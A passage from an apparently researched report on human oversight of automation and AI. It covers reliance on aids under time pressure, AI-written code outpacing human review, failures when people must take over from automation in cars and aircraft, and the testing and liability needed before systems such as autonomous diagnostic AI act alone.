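That is a strong argument for automating the manoeuvre, but it isn't decisive. Inagaki notes that TCAS occasionally gives unnecessary instructions, which an automatic system would also carry out. A simpler remedy was to decide beforehand which source pilots should follow, and international rules now require them to follow TCAS if it contradicts the controller. V1 works similarly. The crew know this speed before the aircraft starts to move, so they don't have to calculate during the takeoff whether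 enough runway remains.

Deciding in advance helps only in situations someone has foreseen. When the operator has to judge a particular case quickly with a tool's help, the result also depends on how the operator behaves under pressure.

### Do people rely more on a tool when they are rushed?

People under time pressure sometimes rely more on a tool, but the evidence is mixed and does not clearly show that they accept more of its errors. Relying on the tool more can even help. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore advice from a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the advice more and did as well as the aid or better.

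Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their own. The system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and the researchers had told participants this.

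| Viewing time | Correct before seeing the system's answer | Correct afterwards | Trials on which they changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

The system helped people most when they had the least time, and it cut the difference in accuracy between having 2 seconds and 10 seconds to decide by more than half. But even with its help, people did much worse than the system alone. The overall figures imply that their final answers were wrong on at least 14 per cent of the trials that the system got right.

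People who saw the photographs for only 2 seconds changed their answers about 20 per cent more often than at 10 seconds. The researchers interpret this as greater reliance on the system, but they also mention another explanation for much of the increase. Initial errors were about 15 per cent more common at 2 seconds, so people disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to change their minds. Most of the increase could therefore have happened without any greater willingness to follow the system.

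When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced the participants' accuracy by 44 per cent of its initial level at 2 seconds, 45 per cent at 5 seconds and 31 per cent at 10 seconds. The difference between these conditions was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each, so the experiment had little chance of detecting even a fairly large effect of time pressure. Participants could not look at the photographs again after seeing the system's answer. A border guard who has time to compare the passport with the traveller again might catch more errors.

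*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a small study of experts, found a similar pattern. In it, 28 people who work in pathology, almost all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They judged 20 images alone and the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

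The researchers counted how often experts who had been on the correct side of 25 per cent tumour cells, a clinically important threshold, switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 per cent. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. The experts also gave the AI's estimates more weight under time pressure, 0.54 compared with 0.48 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate.

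The increase in weight was statistically significant. The increase in error size is less certain, because it rests on 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. We also cannot tell how many of the 38 wrong changes the AI caused, because an expert who judges the same image again after two weeks may give a different answer anyway, and the study had no second round without the AI for comparison.

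The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. But when experts crossed the threshold to agree with it, 38 of the changes were for the worse and 29 were for the better. If treatment depends on which side of the threshold a patient is on, the smaller average error could be misleading.

Baggage screening gives a different result. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices 5 or 10 seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image. The novices searched by moving a small window over the image with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of the image they had uncovered. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time indicated whether the bag contained a threat.

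Participants were right 90.4 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent when they had 5, and the extra mistakes were mainly missed weapons. There was no evidence that participants with less time relied more on the aid. This was sensible, since people were right 88.3 per cent of the time without the aid and 86.3 per cent with it. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments that found more reliance used much stronger time pressure.

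The timing of the advice may also matter. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each bag. Time pressure reduced performance with or without the aid when the advice came before the inspection, but only for people working without the aid when the advice came afterwards. In both experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

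This is a reason to let people look first even when they are in a hurry, as long as they have a few seconds to look. It doesn't help the pilot at V1, who can't inspect the engine before hearing the alert.

These experiments suggest that a designer should not simply try to stop people from relying on a tool under pressure. If a rushed person is right 63 per cent of the time and the tool 92 per cent, the designer should want more reliance. More reliance is pointless if the tool is no better than the rushed person, and dangerous if the tool's errors are more serious. The designer has to measure people's accuracy at the speed they will really work, because testing them unhurried will overstate how accurate they are under pressure.

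### When there are too many decisions

Time pressure can also come from the amount of work. A reviewer with 20 changes to a computer program waiting has less time for each than one with ten, even though none needs a decision within two seconds. AI can create this problem by producing work faster than people can check it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output using AI. Output was measured as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

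The average developer's monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
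| With a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been able to read only a fairly fixed number carefully, and most of the additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human at all. The total had tripled and the share without human review had risen from 11 to 32 per cent, so roughly nine times as many pull requests went through without it.

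This could happen without anyone at the company deciding that AI should take over reviewing. If a rule lets people approve changes without comment, they can formally comply with it however busy they are, and the records won't show whether someone spent ten minutes or ten seconds on a change.

It is less clear that the code got worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. Alternatively, the human reviews may not have been preventing many serious errors, in which case the company lost little by dropping some reviews.

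The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limits on its use, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a few very productive people accounted for much of it. Among those whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

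*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. These may have been easy changes that needed little checking. If so, skipping review was a reasonable use of limited time, but maintainers can know this only by examining a sample of the changes they let through.

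Unlike a pilot at V1, an organisation with too many decisions to review can slow the machine down, hire more reviewers or choose which cases people see. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 20 changes. Spending three minutes on each might catch 15 per cent of the errors. If spending six minutes on a change would catch 40 per cent of its errors, checking ten changes at random would catch 20 per cent of all errors. Checking the ten riskiest would catch 32 per cent if they contained 80 per cent of the errors. The AI alone would approve the other ten, and the organisation should record that instead of having someone click "approve" without reviewing them.

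## What happens when the automation fails and a person must take over?

A person who takes over from failed automation often faces an unusually hard situation, with little recent practice and little idea of what led up to it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the usual way of automating a job causes this. The paper discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but its argument applies to any system that keeps a person as its backup.

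### The ironies of automation

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring and taking over.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. When experienced plant operators change the level of a process, they make a few well-timed adjustments and it settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. A former expert who has only been monitoring the plant may now control it like a beginner. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. People usually have to take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill than on a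 normal day.

Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant works, which they acquire mainly by controlling the plant and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have had those skills.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't get that preparation.

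Experiments on attention dating back to 1950 suggest that even highly motivated people can't watch a machine closely for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the computer is there because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to judge those decisions, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

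Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was too risky. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also mentioned a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, perhaps to keep up their skills.

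Bainbridge's paper is mostly an argument. It predicts that people will recover badly from automation failures, but it doesn't estimate how badly, or how much automation it takes to cause this.

### Experiments on taking over

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied people doing a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, especially if they were less aware of the situation. The slowdown was greatest for people whose system had made and carried out decisions with their consent.

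More automation is supposed to improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them published with another colleague. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

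The meta-analysis ranked the versions in each experiment by how much they automated and by how well people performed with them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse performance.

| Measure | All experiments | Experiments that went from analysing information to choosing actions |
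|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |

The loss therefore seems to increase sharply when the machine moves from analysing information to choosing an action, as the four-function model defines those steps. A nurse who gets an automatic diagnosis still has to think about treatment, but one who gets a recommended treatment may not, and so has less basis for choosing one when the recommendations stop.

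The −0.90 correlation is much less reliable than it looks. The correlations for the individual experiments imply that it comes from only two experiments, both by the same research group. The rankings also reflect only how consistently performance fell, so a fall from 95 to 90 per cent counts the same as a fall from 95 to 30 per cent if both are statistically significant.

The meta-analysis found no level below which adding automation was free of this risk, so there is no good evidence for a general rule that medium automation is best. If people must be able to take over, it recommends keeping them involved in choosing and carrying out actions, although they may then perform worse during normal operation.

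### A life-support system in a space capsule

In one of the more detailed experiments, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*) trained 56 engineering students to look after the simulated air supply of a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair, then keep the air within safe limits by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took.

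One group of students had no aid. A second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had one that also listed what to do. The fourth group's aid carried out the whole procedure once the student approved it. The students with aids worked by hand for 40 minutes, then with the aid for two hours, then by hand for another 40 minutes.

All three aids helped while they worked, and the most automated one helped most. Afterwards, none of the groups had become worse at diagnosing faults. The students whose aids had left the repairs to them were better at keeping the oxygen within limits than at the start, because they had been practising. Those with the most automated aid were slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe the effect as weak, but think it might be larger in real jobs, where people rely on automation for months or years instead of two hours.

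An earlier experiment also found that recovery from a failure was worse mainly when the machine had carried out the actions (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*). This suggests that people lose, or fail to develop, the specific skill that the machine's work replaces. If so, a designer who knows which skill people will need in an emergency can leave that part of the job to them.

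The aid also gave one wrong diagnosis near the end of the two hours. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted it, and the degree of automation made no significant difference. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but had not taken the evidence in. Bainbridge expected the same of people copying numbers into a log.

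The second experiment tested only the most automated aid, with 88 students. Half of them saw it make a mistake early in the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, only 2 of these 44 accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Those who had seen it fail also checked more of the necessary readings throughout, even after their trust had largely recovered. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. One planned failure during training seems a good compromise.

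### Do the findings apply to real operators?

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews followed procedures with different amounts of automation. More automation made them more aware of the situation, and they did no worse when something failed.

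Wickens and colleagues replied that the study hadn't tested a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant didn't close, but the computer system that helped the crews kept working, and it isn't surprising that more help with a fault does no harm while the help is still available. They also objected that the awareness test asked which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that there may have been too few crews to detect a loss. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

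The objection about the valve is convincing, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when a person has to take over. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the evidence for the effect comes mostly from students doing simplified tasks. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the effect applies to complex work.

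It is also unclear how well the findings apply to current AI. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale*, points out that the effect was found in people trained for one narrow task, whereas nearly a billion people now use generative AI, many without any training. Macnamara (2026) adds that older automation followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input. An operator can learn where such automation fails, but this is harder with a system that answers differently each time, so taking over from one could well be more difficult.

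Keeping a simpler aid as a backup may help. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control, giving controllers both an advanced aid and a simple one that highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict. The simple aid could be useful if only the advanced one failed. If both failed, people were worse at noticing, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to know where to look.

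### Cars that need a driver

Driving is the best real test of these ideas, because three arrangements are already on the road.

| System | What the driver does | What happens at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Watches the road all the time | The driver has to notice and act, sometimes without a warning |
| Automation with a hand-back | Can do something else, but must be ready to drive | The car asks the driver to take over, and stops if nobody responds |
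| Driverless taxi | There is no driver | The car stops or pulls over by itself |

Drivers can respond quickly to a request to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels a little over 80 metres in that time.

The average response time is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need, because the slow responses are the dangerous ones. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers in a simulator to take over in non-emergency conditions, and some took about 25 seconds. If cars gave seven seconds' warning and 2 per cent of drivers needed longer, 2,000 out of 100,000 hand-backs would happen before the driver was ready.

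Drivers can also take back the wheel before they are able to drive well. In a test of warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle, drivers could take control within a couple of seconds in both cases, but those given five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

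A car that asks the driver to take over needs a plan for drivers who do not respond. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to stop in that case, normally after giving the driver at least ten seconds to respond. If the driver has fallen asleep, the car ends up stationary on a motorway, which is dangerous, but much less so than a moving car that nobody is driving.

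Driver assistance has a worse problem, because a system that hasn't detected an obstacle can't warn the driver about it. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, reported on its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. It counted 211 crashes in which the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or lessen the impact. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot let them do.

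Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall was enough, because cars with the new software were still crashing. In October 2025 it also began investigating Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. Some drivers said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

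These investigations show that many drivers were not doing the job the design depended on, but they can't establish whether driver assistance makes driving more dangerous overall. That would require data on how many miles people drove with it, on what sort of roads, and how often they crashed on similar roads without it. Driver assistance may also prevent crashes, and prevented crashes leave no record.

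*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly automated, while others did not. Even if most drivers stay attentive, the few who don't can account for many of the crashes.

### Cars that stop by themselves

A driverless taxi can't rely on its passenger to take over. If it reaches its limits, it has to stop somewhere reasonably safe. Staff can advise it remotely, but they are not there to take the wheel in an emergency.

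*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than the researchers would have expected from human drivers. The confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 99 per cent, because such crashes are rare. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less common.

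The researchers work for Waymo, so it matters how they estimated the human crash rate. They used police records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. They left out motorways, where the taxis mostly did not carry passengers at the time, and adjusted for the parts of each city where the taxis drove most. They also adjusted for minor crashes that people don't report to the police, which raises the human rate and makes the taxis look better. This last adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo has to report even small crashes, but its size is uncertain. The adjustment matters less for serious crashes, which people rarely fail to report.

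The human crash rate also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars without modern safety equipment. A city can use that rate to judge whether the taxis would make its streets safer, but it overstates the crash risk of a sober, careful person in a new car.

The study covers 56.7 million miles, which is too few to show much about deaths. Americans have roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over that distance.

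It also doesn't prove that the taxis are safer because no person has to take over. They have more sensors than most cars with driver assistance and drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped in detail. But limiting where the taxis drive is part of what lets the AI replace the driver, because a company that can't ask a driver for help has to keep its cars out of places they can't handle.

Pulling over to stop isn't always safe either. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is a sensible fallback after most crashes, but in doing so it dragged her about 20 feet.

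Many cars can also need help at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo taxis stopped and blocked traffic while waiting for remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. One taxi waiting for a minute does little harm, but dozens of stopped taxis can hold up an ambulance. A fallback that depends on remote staff has to be tested with far more requests than they receive on a normal day.

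### Do people lose their skills?

Bainbridge's claim that skills fade has some recent support from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

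After the AI was introduced, the doctors used it for some patients but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

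But something other than lost skill may have caused it. The study was not randomised, and the patients after the change may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Venet Osmani, who researches AI in medicine at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired.

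Doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of the patients they examined with AI, a lower share than they had found without it before. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions seem to have changed. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose much skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, a problem of attention that could disappear more quickly than a loss of skill.

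Even a real loss of skill wouldn't necessarily be a reason to stop using the AI. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they ever use AI. After they adopt it, they find them in 34 per cent of patients with its help, but in only 22 per cent when it is unavailable. Patients are still better off on average unless the AI is unavailable more than half the time.

Loss of skill matters much more when the person is there specifically to take over when the machine fails. A hospital whose AI breaks down for one day a month can postpone that day's colonoscopies, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the plane immediately. The hospital could also have doctors do some colonoscopies without AI and measure how many adenomas they find, which would keep them in practice and reveal any decline. However, those patients wouldn't get the AI's help.

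### When a human backup is the worst option

Relying on a person as backup can be more dangerous than either leaving the person in control or giving the machine its own safe fallback. In a hypothetical transport system that runs a million trips, human drivers with good decision support have 20 accidents. The automation has 2 accidents while working normally, but it reaches its limits 1,000 times.

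| Arrangement | Accidents in normal operation | Accidents at the limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person drives with decision support | – | – | 20 |
| Automation, with a person who takes over | 2 | 3% of 1,000 = 30 | 32 |
| Automation, with an automatic safe stop | 2 | 0.5% of 1,000 = 5 | 7 |

The automation drives much better than people do, but the system as a whole is less safe than human drivers if the person who has to take over fails 3 per cent of the time. It is safer only if that person fails less than 1.8 per cent of the time.

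Improving the automation might not reduce the number of accidents that happen when a person must take over. Suppose engineers halve the number of times the automation reaches its limits, from 1,000 to 500. If people then get so little practice that they fail in 6 per cent of takeovers instead of 3, there are still 30 accidents.

The result depends on whether the safe stop is as reliable as the table assumes. The machine has to recognise when it has reached its limits, which may require independent monitoring, and the stop has to work even when part of the system is broken. If stopping failed 3 per cent of the time, it would be no safer than the human backup. A company therefore has to test the fallback as seriously as it tests normal driving.

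A person can still be a good backup if there is plenty of time. A ship's officer who gets ten minutes' warning can look at the radar and the chart before taking control. The machine should stay in control until the officer has taken over, instead of disengaging when the warning sounds.

### When there is no safe stop

Some tasks, such as flying an aircraft or keeping a patient on a ventilator, have no safe stop. For these, Bainbridge's advice depends on how long the system can run safely without intervention. If it can run for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening and take over. If it fails within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If nobody can build one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

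Between these extremes, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic. This takes frequent training on a realistic simulator, and it works only for foreseen kinds of failure. If there are too many steps for a person to complete in time, the machine should do some of them.

Air France flight 447 shows how hard it can be for a person to take over when automation fails. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew did not recover from the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

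The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. The aircraft had been flying steadily until the autopilot disconnected, and it would probably have stayed safe if the pilots had changed very little. But they had to work this out at night, in turbulence, while alarms sounded, with no training in handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Bainbridge had described almost exactly this situation 26 years earlier.

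Flying the whole way across the Atlantic by hand would have tired the pilots and probably caused other mistakes. More practice at flying by hand at high altitude would have had fewer drawbacks, and airlines introduced more of this training after the crash.

The autopilot could also have kept more control. The standard response to unreliable airspeed is to hold a known nose angle and engine power, which doesn't require a speed reading. An autopilot that did this might have kept the aircraft level long enough for the crew to understand the problem, or for the ice to clear.

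## What must be shown before a system is given control, and who answers for it?

Nobody catches the errors of a system that acts alone, so whoever authorises it needs good evidence that it rarely makes serious ones. The lower the acceptable failure rate, the more cases that evidence requires.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every case, and the cases are independent. The probability that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

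(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to

p = 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, 3,000 cases without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, and more if the system fails even once.

| Failures during the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
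|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

The worst accidents are so rare that showing a system has fewer of them takes an impractical amount of testing. Driverless taxis would have to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show that they have fewer deaths per mile than American drivers. Waymo's study covered about a quarter of that distance. Companies therefore rely on more common events, such as injuries, which is reasonable if whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths.

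Testing people and AI together on deliberately chosen bad cases can reveal how a system fails, but not how often, because the tester decides how many bad cases to include.

The rule also assumes that future cases will be like the tested ones. Suppose a delivery robot completes 30,000 trips in dry weather without an accident. In winter, 5 per cent of its trips are in snow, and it has an accident on 1 in 50 of those. Its overall accident rate that winter is 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate that the test seemed to rule out. Another 30,000 dry trips would not have revealed the problem, but 300 trips in snow almost certainly would have.

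A software update, a new camera or a different group of patients can change a system's failure rate. Testers can also overcount their evidence by treating a thousand video frames from one drive as a thousand independent cases.

### The first autonomous diagnosis

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. A clinic photographs the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy and should see an eye specialist.

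*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind this decision. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care clinics in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training.

Certified photographers then examined the same patients with a different camera, which covered more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers graded those images without seeing the AI's results. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept IDx away from it until the data were final, so the company could not adjust the system during the trial.

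The two main endpoints were sensitivity and specificity.

| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The AI detected 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Of the 581 people it cleared, 25 had the disease, or about 1 in 23.

The trial did not establish that the system's sensitivity is above 85 per cent, because the confidence interval extends below that. The formal test was whether sensitivity was above 75 per cent, and the system passed comfortably. It also detected all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. That is encouraging, but a system that missed 17 per cent of such cases would still have a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 16.

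The trial did not compare the AI with doctors. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, eye specialists who examined patients directly detected between 33 and 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, so for many patients the alternative to the AI is no examination.

An almost identical version of the system had detected 97 per cent of cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues say detection fell to 87 per cent partly because the reference standard was stricter, and partly because the patients were less selected and the photographers less experienced. Someone relying on the laboratory result would have expected the system to miss 3 cases in 100, but it missed 13.

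### When the AI has no answer

IDx-DR checks the quality of each image within seconds and alerts the operator if it is too poor. After three failed attempts, the operator dilates the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. Even so, 33 of the 852 people whose images the experts could grade never got a result from the AI, and ten of those 33 had the disease.

The trial left these people out when calculating sensitivity, so their safety depends on what the clinic does next. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's summary, a clinic must immediately retest such patients or refer them to an eye specialist. If the clinic refers all of them, 183 of the 208 people with the disease reach a specialist, or 88 per cent. If it sends them home, only 83 per cent do. The benefit of referring them all seems to clearly outweigh the 23 unnecessary appointments that result.

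Another 40 people had no usable grade from the experts. If the AI had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

The FDA authorised the system only for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a new study that the manufacturer ran at eight clinics when it later wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera. Running a new study is the right response when conditions change.

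IDx-DR also looks for only one disease. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI gave 6 of them a normal result. In its instructions, the FDA warns clinics to screen for glaucoma separately, but a patient told that the eye test was normal may not realise that it checked for only one disease.

### Who pays for a wrong diagnosis?

IDx accepted responsibility for the system's errors and, according to the cardiology magazine DAIC, bought insurance to cover injuries to patients. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous medical AI as AI that makes clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability.

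This is fair, because a family doctor who never interprets the image cannot catch the error, while the company can improve the software. But a recent review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, calls the arrangement exceptional. The arrangement also depends on contracts. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) point out in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* that a developer can negotiate a cap on what it pays or make the hospital pay for its own staff's mistakes. A clinic that sent home a patient with unreadable images might well be liable itself.

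Saenz and colleagues, who include the founder of IDx, also discuss when a doctor might be liable. According to legal scholars, a doctor risks liability by ignoring a correct recommendation that matches standard care, or by following a wrong one that departs from it. In experiments, many mock jurors did not hold the doctor liable in the second case.

If real juries agree, doctors will be legally safest when they do what the AI recommends, whether or not they think it is right. That may be acceptable if the AI is more accurate than they are, but it undermines supervised mode, which depends on doctors being willing to overrule the AI. Few such cases have reached court, so the law is unsettled.

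When several companies build and run a system, each may blame the others. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* mentions one solution from air travel, where the Montreal Convention assigns liability to one class of parties by default. An injured passenger can claim from the airline without proving which component failed. A similar rule for autonomous AI would let a patient claim from the manufacturer or the hospital, and those two would then settle who pays.

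### Newer systems that act without a clinician

Two recent examples, from Germany and Utah, take different approaches to proving that a system can work alone.

On 2 September 2026, the German company Vara announced European certification for an AI that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that all other mammograms still go to radiologists. In an earlier study of 461,818 women, screening with Vara's AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 under the usual double reading, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

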